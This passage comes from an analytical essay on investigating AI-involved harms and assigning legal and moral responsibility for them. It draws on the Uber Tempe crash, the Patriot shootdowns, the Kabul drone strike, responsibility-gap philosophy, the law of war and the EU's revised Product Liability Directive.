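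Uber's software combined data from eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object and predicted its path, partly from its earlier positions. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded those positions. Uber also hadn't designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took the pedestrian for | Predicted path |
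|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

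The software did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before hard braking, to avoid violent reactions to false alarms and to let the operator act, but the operator got no alert when the pause began. Uber had also designed the software not to brake hard if that would only soften an unavoidable crash. After the pause, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit the pedestrian.

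An inquiry that relied on the operator's interview would have been wrong about what she was doing before the impact. She had looked down about six seconds before the car hit and up about one second before. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet and that her personal phone was in her purse. The tablet's data showed no such interaction, and a streaming company's records showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip.

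The road video could also have misled them. The pedestrian becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. But investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that people could see much better than the video suggested. A police officer driving the same car slowly could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away.

The investigation also compared the crash with several alternatives.

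| What changes | Estimated result | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's standard emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, stays on | No crash in 17 of 20 simulations, and an impact below 10 mph in the other three | Volvo |
| Uber's software from September 2018 replaces the original | No crash | Uber |
| The operator is watching the road | Probably no crash, or a less severe one | NTSB |

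Volvo and Uber both had a stake in the results of their own simulations. Volvo's simulation also assumed perfect sensors, although Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got broadly similar results with a real car and a dummy. Uber's newer software changed several features at once, so its simulation doesn't show how much each change mattered.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the effect of one of those features, the one-second pause. If the software had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within its limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake, the car would still have hit the pedestrian at about 30 to 35 mph. Removing the pause alone would therefore have achieved little, and recognising the danger earlier would have helped much more.

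The estimate for an attentive operator seems cautious. According to the NTSB, she needed to brake fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving a bend. That figure appears to treat the car as travelling at full speed until it stops. She would have had about 2.6 seconds, based on the recorded distance and braking rate.

### Probable cause and contributing factors

The NTSB named one probable cause, the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone was distracting her. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators, and failure to counter automation complacency, the inattention that develops when people monitor a system that rarely fails. Other factors it listed were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

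The misclassification appears outside that list, in a finding that Uber had not adequately managed the risks of its software's limitations. But if the simulations are right, correcting either the software's error or the operator's distraction would probably have prevented the crash, so both pass the but-for test.

According to the report, developers should expect errors from experimental software and provide safeguards against them. The operator was the last safeguard. Chen and colleagues similarly hold a checking agent responsible for an error it was supposed to catch. "Probable cause" therefore includes a judgement about each party's role and is not a ranking of influence.

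The software may also have influenced the operator before that night. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of complacency. About five months before the crash, Uber had started using one operator per car instead of two. Supervisors rarely checked videos of operators, although their checks found 18 people breaking the phone policy in less than a year. The evidence doesn't show whether this operator would have streamed a programme while driving an ordinary car, so it is unclear how much of her inattention the automation caused.

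### The Patriot shootings

The US Patriot system uses radar to track aircraft and missiles, and software to classify them. On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and had shown it heading for the battery.

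The crew's second source was identification friend or foe (IFF), an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The Tornado didn't answer. With about a minute to decide, the crew fired in what they believed was self-defence.

A British board of inquiry examined the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and statements from witnesses in both countries. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors, which involve both machines and people:

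- The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when the threat from Iraq was much narrower. A Tornado descending to land met them.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for another IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
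- The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The remaining factors were the rules of engagement, the planning of routes and airspace, and misleading instructions for aircraft without working IFF.

US Central Command's public account was much narrower. In the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), officials said that a failure in the aircraft's IFF had led the Patriot system to misidentify it, and they found no negligence by the crew. The full US report may have said more, but a reader of this summary would conclude that the British machine had failed. The British board accepted that the aircraft had a fault but also found that the American classification criteria were too broad. A finding of "machine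 error" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which machine was at fault and what the error was.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, and accounts of the machine's mistake differ. According to Central Command's summary, as described in a news report reprinted by the AI Incident Database, a battery misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile, and a command centre then designated its path as a missile track. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, writes that radar interference had created a track where there was no missile. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found the jet. Better recognition of aircraft would address the error in Central Command's account, but might do nothing about a track created by interference.

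Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied Patriot for decades, also explains how a new human check went wrong. After the Tornado was lost, commanders kept launchers on standby to allow a second look before firing. When the false track appeared, an officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so making a launcher ready caused it to fire. The officer either didn't know this or forgot it.

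An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and argues that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He explains persuasively why they trusted the system, but he doesn't set out the evidence needed to judge what the officer could have noticed after launch.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that investigators often had too little data to establish the exact causes of such incidents. It still identified three general weaknesses: unreliable IFF, poor sharing of information between air-defence systems, and a largely automatic operating method that didn't suit the conditions. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles.

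There were more than 4,500 friendly flights for every missile. If that ratio were the starting odds, a "missile" label would need a likelihood ratio above 4,500 to be more likely right than wrong. The comparison is crude, because many flights never came near a Patriot battery or looked like a missile. But it shows why rare classification errors could be dangerous even if the system performed well against real missiles.

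### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military had received intelligence about an imminent attack and had watched one of the victims, Ahmadi, from the air for eight hours. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first called it "a righteous strike" but on 17 September called it a "horrible tragedy", Coffee or Die reports.

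Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then led a separate investigation. He interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved, and reconstructed the events independently, according to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021). Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) reports that his team reviewed the strike team's communications and the same intelligence the strike team had. He blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021).

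Confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information to fit an existing belief, can make several sources seem to agree when none of them adds much evidence. Suppose a team starts with a 10% probability that a driver is an attacker, then makes six observations that are each equally likely for an attacker and an ordinary worker. The correct estimate is still 10%. But if the team treats each observation as twice as likely for an attacker, the odds rise 64-fold and the estimate reaches 88%.

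An AI component could start this process by supplying the first suspicion, but in Kabul people started it without one. An investigator who found a classifier's flag at the start of a similar file would still have to ask whether the team already had the same suspicion. The human process used as a baseline may also be prone to serious errors.

Said's investigators found a child in the video two minutes before the launch. "They 100% did not pick up on the child," he said of the strike team, according to CBS News. Coffee or Die's *'Evidence of a Child' Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reports that he also acknowledged having weeks to review data that the team had to absorb within hours. The recording proves that the information was available, but to judge whether the team should have noticed the child, an investigator would need to watch it at the original speed, on the same screen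 and with the same distractions.

### Why safety investigations avoid blame

An NTSB investigation does not determine anyone's rights or liabilities, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Service Inquiry (SI)* (2013) similarly describes the purpose of military inquiries as understanding what happened and preventing it from happening again.

One reason for this separation is that people have less motive to hide a mistake if investigators aren't trying to punish them, and a company may share more data. Another is that an inquiry focused on misconduct can stop too soon. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed its rules, so a search for rule-breaking could have ended there. The British board instead made 12 recommendations, and the commander who reviewed its work added others, including a cockpit warning for every kind of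 IFF failure.

Said's investigation mixed the two purposes. He looked for breaches of the law and criminal negligence, found neither, and described an "aggregate process breakdown". Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* criticises the findings as too narrow, because Said repeatedly warned against applying them to the whole drone programme. That warning may have been reasonable for details specific to Kabul, but confirmation bias could affect any team that watches someone it already suspects.

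Blame is harder to keep out of an investigation than out of court, because when a public report names an operator's failure as the probable cause, most readers will see it as an accusation, whatever the law says.

### When the investigated body controls the evidence

Uber supplied the software log and a playback of the sensor data from the Tempe crash. Investigators checked the car's movements against separate Volvo recorders, which agreed, and obtained the streaming records through the police. But they relied on Uber's own simulation for the effect of the new software. The independent records were therefore better evidence of what the car and the operator did than of how different software would have behaved.

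The British board had to rely on the US Army, and credited its cooperation with making an accurate account of the Tornado's loss possible. With less cooperation, the board could have had the wreckage and the faulty IFF but little evidence about the classification criteria or the missing codes.

After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon controlled the evidence and the investigation. Central Command's review and Said's reached largely the same conclusions, which is somewhat reassuring because Said was outside the strike team's chain of command. But both reviews were done within the Pentagon, so their agreement is weaker evidence than confirmation by an outside body. The full report is classified, and the public received a one-page fact sheet, according to Just Security's *The Missing Kabul Drone Strike Report*. Outsiders can read that confirmation bias occurred, but they can't check which observations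 the team misread or whether better software or more time would have helped.

### A procedure for an AI component

The following procedure is based on these investigations and the earlier evidence from experiments, reruns and provenance records. It is not an established standard.

1. **Freeze the evidence.** Preserve the inputs, the model version, its settings and the logs before anyone updates the system. Include the items that filters removed and the original order of any list.
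2. **Rebuild what each person saw and when.** Record separately what was available, what appeared on the screen and what the person noticed. The child in the Kabul video was available to the team, but nobody noticed.
3. **Interview people before they learn the outcome in detail.** This is sometimes impossible, as it was for the Tempe operator. Investigators can still take a first account before showing the person any logs or video, and keep it separate from later interviews. Self-reports are unreliable even when people are sincere, so the accounts need checking against records.
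4. **Rerun the system.** First check that an unedited rerun reproduces the original event. Then remove the AI output, and in a separate test replace it with the correct one, changing nothing else. If a person made the final decision, show the resulting files to comparable people who don't know what happened.
5. **Report the result for each baseline.** Give the uncertainty too, and keep any judgement about who should have prevented the harm separate from the causal findings.

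For the Tornado, step 4 would start with the "missile" label. Correcting it to "friendly aircraft" would almost certainly have prevented the shot. Removing it would have left the crew with an unidentified object that didn't answer the IFF query. They would probably have held fire, because Patriot was assigned to engage only missiles in that war, according to the Defense Science Board. The label therefore looks decisive under both baselines. The IFF fault does too, since a working reply would have prevented the label, and a report that gave only one of these results would be misleading.

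### How recent proposals compare

Proposals from 2025 and 2026 cover parts of this procedure. The provenance records that PROV-AGENT and Alnasir describe would preserve much of what is needed for step 1. Of the proposals discussed so far, these records are the closest to a flight recorder for AI. DoVer and CausalFlow automate corrected reruns of AI agents, which is most of step 4. Pakhomov and Nijkamp add the essential check that an unedited replay matches the original.

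These proposals concentrate on software. The Tempe car also recorded video of where the operator was looking, and investigators could not have explained why nobody braked from the software log alone. Filming every analyst in a targeting office would be intrusive, and a video of someone's face doesn't reveal what they concluded. Saving a copy of the screen and having analysts enter their own judgement before they see the AI's output would probably be more useful and easier for staff to accept.

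Proposals for better logs also leave open who can secure and examine them. The EU AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, much less than the 20 months between the Tempe crash and the final report. This matters less if an outside investigator can copy the evidence immediately, and the NTSB began work on the Tempe case the day after the crash. For an AI recorder, someone other than the system's owner would similarly need the right to seal the logs and the model on the first day.

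## Who is responsible once the causes are known

Suppose an inquiry has traced the causes in the running example with three sources. The classifier's flag supplied 42% of the movement in the log-odds, but it involved no wrongdoing, since the classifier raised false alarms at the documented rate and nobody misused it. The intercept supplied only 26%, but its translator did wrong by skipping a required check that would have shown the speakers were discussing another building.

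A causal share doesn't measure what each person controlled, what they could have known or what their job required. Blog of the APA (2023) describes the usual philosophical view that people are responsible for something only if they controlled the actions that caused it and were in a position to know what they were doing. When software supplies part of the evidence, it can be hard to find anyone who meets both conditions.

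### The person who decides

Under the simplest rule, whoever approved the decision is responsible for all of it. That person had the last chance to stop it, and the rule gives them a strong reason to check it first. Victims also know whom to ask. *Killer robots* (Sparrow, 2007) compares this approach to the one used for long-range artillery, where an officer who orders fire accepts the risk that some shells will land off target.

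The objection to holding the decision-maker responsible is that they may have lacked the necessary knowledge. When the analyst had relied on the classifier's flag and nothing in the file showed it, the commander calculated 88.9% although the evidence supported only 75%. Holding the commander responsible for everything can also weaken the incentive to fix the software. Dorsey (2025) notes in *Proportionality under Pressure* that people often treat errors in decision-support systems as non-critical because they presume a human will correct them.

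Defenders of the rule can reply that answering for a decision doesn't always mean deserving blame for it. A commander who made a reasonable mistake may still owe the victims an explanation and have a duty to fix the process. This is a good reason to keep a named person in charge, but it leaves open whether anyone deserves punishment and who should pay.

### When nobody could have foreseen the output

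*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine transfers control to the operator through a manual that sets out what the machine will do. The operator is responsible for using the machine as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it behaves differently.

A machine that keeps learning upsets this arrangement because nobody can write down in advance what it will do. In one of Matthias's examples, an elevator system that adapts to traffic leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting causes a large financial loss. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, so Matthias thinks blaming it would be unjust.

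Sparrow makes a similar argument about weapons that choose their own targets. The programmers are not at fault if they disclosed the weapon's limitations, or if it learned to behave in ways they couldn't predict. The commander is not at fault if he or she couldn't control the weapon's choices. The machine can't be responsible either, because punishment makes sense only for something that can suffer. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control but cannot bear full responsibility. He concludes that using the weapons would be unethical.

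He also extends the problem to decisions that people make. His example is a fighter pilot whose display shows icons that an AI generated from radar and other sensors. The icons indicate, among other things, whether each aircraft is a friend or an enemy. If the AI is wrong, it is unclear whether we can still hold the pilot responsible for firing.

The argument is weaker for a classifier with known error rates. Its users can predict that it will flag some civilian buildings, though not which ones. If a commander approved 1,000 flagged buildings on the classifier's output alone, about 600 of them would be civilian, and the commander could have known this in advance. Matthias rejects statistical knowledge as an answer because it doesn't guarantee that a particular machine will avoid errors. But we routinely hold people responsible for taking risks they know only as rates, as in the artillery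 example.

His argument is stronger when the error rate itself was unknowable, or when nobody could realistically supervise the system. He points out that a human expert can't always check every output, because people often build such machines for places where no expert is available. Supervision also fails if the machine works too fast to follow or has information its operator lacks.

Others propose assigning responsibility in advance. *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* (Schulzke) argues that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) suggests that someone could accept responsibility for a machine's future actions in exchange for holding a prestigious office. Both proposals ensure that someone is held responsible, but agreeing to take the blame doesn't make a person blameworthy.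 They also suit a general better than a junior reviewer, who has little prestige and no say in which software the unit uses.

### Many hands

Sometimes responsibility is hard to assign because too many people contributed. Blanchard and Bruun describe the "many hands problem", in which a system's behaviour reflects decisions by different people at every stage from design to use. With decision-support systems, the relevant choices may also be made early in planning an attack, when they are harder to trace.

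Responsibility can seem to disappear when several people each skip a check. Suppose five people each skip one that would have had an independent 20% chance of catching an outdated database entry. Each can truthfully say that their own check would probably have missed it. But if all five had checked, the chance of at least one catching it would have been 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

A court that asked whether any one employee's failure more likely than not caused the harm would clear all five, but it would find their employer liable if it asked the same question about the organisation as a whole. This is a strong argument for holding organisations responsible for the whole process and each employee responsible for their own task. The drawback is that an organisation can pay compensation without anyone changing how they work.

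### The operator who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over an automated system. She says the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

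The aftermath of the Tempe crash partly fits this description. In 2019, prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Yet the NTSB had also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of operators.

The main reply is that some operators do have control. The Tempe operator could have braked if she had been watching the road. She and Uber can both be at fault, so the example is better evidence that an inquiry shouldn't stop at the operator than that she shouldn't be blamed at all. Elish's argument applies more strongly to an officer who has 20 seconds to approve a target and isn't expected to look at the underlying intelligence.

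Experiments suggest that the public tends to excuse machines when a human has also made a mistake. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one had made an error, participants blamed that one more, but when both had, they blamed the machine less.

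The pattern is different when people judge a single decision-maker. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments on bail decisions, each with 200 participants. Participants blamed an AI and a human about equally for the same task, but assigned the human more of the kinds of responsibility that concern present and future duties.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had 2,000 US adults judge a doctor whose decision to accept or reject an AI's treatment advice had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants were less inclined to hold the doctor liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly reduce how liable they judged the doctor to be.

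If real jurors think the same way, doctors have a legal reason to follow AI advice, which could increase its influence. All three studies used short written scenarios that told participants what each party had done. Jurors in a real case would first have to work out whether the advice had affected the decision.

### The law of war

An attacking force must do everything feasible to verify that its target is military, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it isn't. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), published after the first reports that US forces had struck the Minab school using outdated data, argues that the United States clearly failed to take all feasible precautions. That argument concerns the whole verification process, so it doesn't depend on how much Maven contributed.

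Relying on a decision-support system doesn't by itself break the law. According to Blanchard and Bruun, experts and states broadly accept that commanders may use automated tools to inform their legal judgements within limits, but states are still debating what those limits are. The law assesses a commander's judgement by the information reasonably available at the time. That information can include the tool's documentation, so a commander who ignored its stated false-alarm rate will find that hard to defend.

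AI can also raise the standard a military has to meet. If software can compare old and new images of a site in seconds, a check that was once too slow for a long target list may become feasible. The military could then fail in its duty by not using AI, as well as by trusting it too much.

In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) object to treating these systems as harmless aids, arguing that they increasingly help to identify, select and nominate targets, and that speed and cognitive bias can distort human oversight. One possible safeguard is the legal review that many states must carry out before adopting a new weapon or method of warfare. Blanchard and Bruun report that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants these reviews to cover software that influences how weapons are used, but states have not settled whether they should.

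Criminal guilt requires more than a failed precaution. Human Rights Watch describes war crimes as serious violations that individuals commit deliberately or recklessly, although international courts have differed on whether recklessness is enough. Evidence of what commanders knew is therefore more useful to a prosecutor than a measure of how much an AI tool's output contributed to the decision. If commanders knew that the tool often mislabelled civilians and chose a review that couldn't catch those mistakes, the case against them would be stronger than if they had trusted faulty test results.

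Commanders can also be guilty of crimes their subordinates committed. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a commander is responsible if they knew or should have known that forces under their effective control were committing crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish those crimes. The United States has not joined the court.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is liable only if a subordinate has committed a crime. If a classifier mislabels a school and every officer honestly believes the label, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for, even if the process was careless.

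State responsibility avoids much of this difficulty. A state answers for what its armed forces do, so victims don't have to identify which officer or tool was at fault. Human Rights Watch says a government that violates the laws of war must make full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation. But a reasonable mistake made after every feasible precaution may not be a violation. Even after a clear violation, victims often have no court where they can force a foreign government to pay.

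### Dividing compensation

Many civil courts use comparative fault, which gives each responsible party a percentage of the fault, but these percentages are not Shapley values. Under the American Law Institute's influential restatement of the rules in the United States, courts should consider both the nature of each party's risky conduct and how strongly it was connected to the harm. A calculation that a flag supplied 42% of the evidence would help only in assessing the strength of that connection.

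Suppose a court sets a patient's losses at €300,000 and finds the software's manufacturer 60% at fault, the hospital 30% and the patient 10%. If each party pays only its own share, the manufacturer owes €180,000 and the hospital €90,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full €270,000 from either one, which must then try to recover the other's share. This protects the patient if one of them is bankrupt or hard to sue.

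### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

Comparative fault requires someone to have been at fault. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a manufacturer that was not negligent can still be liable for damage caused by its defective product. The directive counts software as a product, including AI that customers use through an online service.

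The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still applies to earlier ones. Less than four months before that December date, only three of the 27 member states had finished writing the rules into national law and another twelve had drafts, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

The scope is narrower than "harm caused by AI" might suggest:

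| Example | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A defective diagnostic tool leads to treatment that injures a patient | Yes | Personal injury |
| A recruitment tool unfairly rejects a candidate | No | Discrimination alone doesn't count as damage |
| An AI agent loses a customer's money | No | Financial loss alone doesn't count |
| Software corrupts a company's business data | No | Only individuals can claim, and professional data are excluded |
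| A targeting system supplied only to US forces contributes to deaths in Iran | No | Nobody supplied or used the product in the EU |

The French AI news site ActuIA illustrates the third row with JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that the Directive covers harm to people but not lost money. Other national laws may still help with such losses.

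The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) sets another limit in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, which state that information is not a product. The rules would therefore probably not cover an outdated database entry, but they would cover a classifier that misreads images. A language model's false answer is harder to classify, because the answer is information but defective software may have produced it.

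The recitals also deal with part of Matthias's problem. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. However, manufacturers can usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while they controlled the product. Member states may remove this defence in some circumstances, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it.

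Failing to give a warning can count as a defect too. If the whole purpose of a product is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, a court must consider whether it failed to do so. Manufacturers can't protect themselves simply by listing every danger in the manual. They have to allow for foreseeable misuse, including a user's lack of concentration, which should make it harder to blame everything on a tired operator.

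Claimants who present enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which may mean organising its records instead of handing over millions of lines of logs. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the required evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

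Disclosure under the Directive helps a patient more with proving that the model was defective than with proving that its output influenced the doctor. The manufacturer may have the model and its test results, but the hospital usually has the records of what the doctor saw and did. The Directive doesn't regulate disclosure by third parties, so the patient may have to rely on national rules or sue the hospital as well to get those records.

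The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The court presumes the link if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect. It can also presume the defect or the link if the claimant shows that it is likely but proving it would be excessively difficult, for example because of the AI's complexity. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

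A court also presumes that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules, such as a requirement that it be able to record logs. This will matter little at first for high-risk AI because the AI Act's logging duties don't apply yet.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to sue people and companies for negligence involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want new liability rules, while the centre-right says the AI Act is enough. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) adds that recent incidents have widened the debate to harm during testing, before a system goes on sale.

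Bringing back the 2022 text unchanged would do little for decisions like those discussed here. Its recitals excluded damage caused by a person who had merely taken an AI's advice into account, on the grounds that causation would be no harder to prove than without AI. The experiments on doctors and judges suggest this was too optimistic, because people's own accounts and ordinary records often can't show whether the advice changed the decision.

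### A claim with four sources

In a hospital version of the worked example, a doctor gives a risky treatment if the probability of a disease is at least 80%. For one patient, the probability starts at 10%. An AI tool flags the patient's scan, with a likelihood ratio of 6. A colleague's examination (likelihood ratio 4), a blood test (3) and a language model's assessment of separate records (5) also point to the disease. Together, the four results raise the probability to 97.6%. The doctor treats the patient, who turns out not to have had the disease and suffers a serious injury from the treatment.

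The injury is covered, and we can assume the hospital bought the scan tool after the new rules took effect. The patient then has to show that the tool was defective. One wrong flag isn't enough, because even a good tool sometimes raises false alarms. The evidence of a defect would be much stronger if disclosure showed that the tool flags 10% of healthy patients on most scanners but 30% on the model this hospital uses, and that the manufacturer never corrected the problem.

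The manufacturer's best argument about causation is that the decision was overdetermined. Without the flag, the estimate from the other three sources would have been 87.0%, and the doctor would still have treated the patient.

But the Directive requires a link between the *defect* and the damage, so the natural baseline is the same tool without the defect. As in the earlier comparison of baselines, an unflagged scan (likelihood ratio 4/9) would have lowered the estimate to 74.8%, and the doctor would not have given the treatment. The patient can therefore pass the but-for test even though removing the flag from the evidence would not change the decision.

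A tool without the defect might still have flagged this scan. Suppose the 10% of healthy patients it would flag are all among the 30% that the defective tool flags. Two-thirds of the false alarms at this hospital would then be due to the defect, so there would be a 67% chance that it caused this one. National courts often require a higher probability. But unnecessary treatment is a typical result of a false alarm, so the court may presume that the defect caused it unless the manufacturer disproves the link.

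The manufacturer could try to show that the defect made no difference by running a corrected version of the tool on the stored scan. If the corrected version also flags the scan, the defect made no difference. If it doesn't, the manufacturer could still argue that the doctor would have acted at 74.8% certainty, but proving this would require evidence of how certain the doctor needed to be before acting.

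The claim is much harder to make if the other evidence was stronger. If the blood test had a likelihood ratio of 5 instead of 3, the estimate would have been 83.2% even if the tool had correctly left the scan unflagged. The defect would then fail the but-for test under both baselines.

Some legal systems relax the test in such cases. The American Law Institute gives the example of three people who carelessly lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain. The force of any two would have pushed it over, so none of the three was necessary, but the law treats each as a cause. The flag has a similar role, since the flag and any two of the other sources would have been enough for the doctor to act.

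A European court need not follow that rule, because the Directive doesn't define causation and national laws differ. The comparison is also imperfect, because the three people at the overlook were all careless, while here the other sources may have been misleading without anyone being careless. The manufacturer could argue that the patient would have suffered the same injury without anyone's fault, and many courts might accept that.

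If the patient proves causation, a doctor's carelessness doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes. The patient can recover the full loss from the manufacturer, less any reduction for the patient's own fault. The manufacturer can then try to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law, but the two would have to argue over their shares without the Directive's presumptions.
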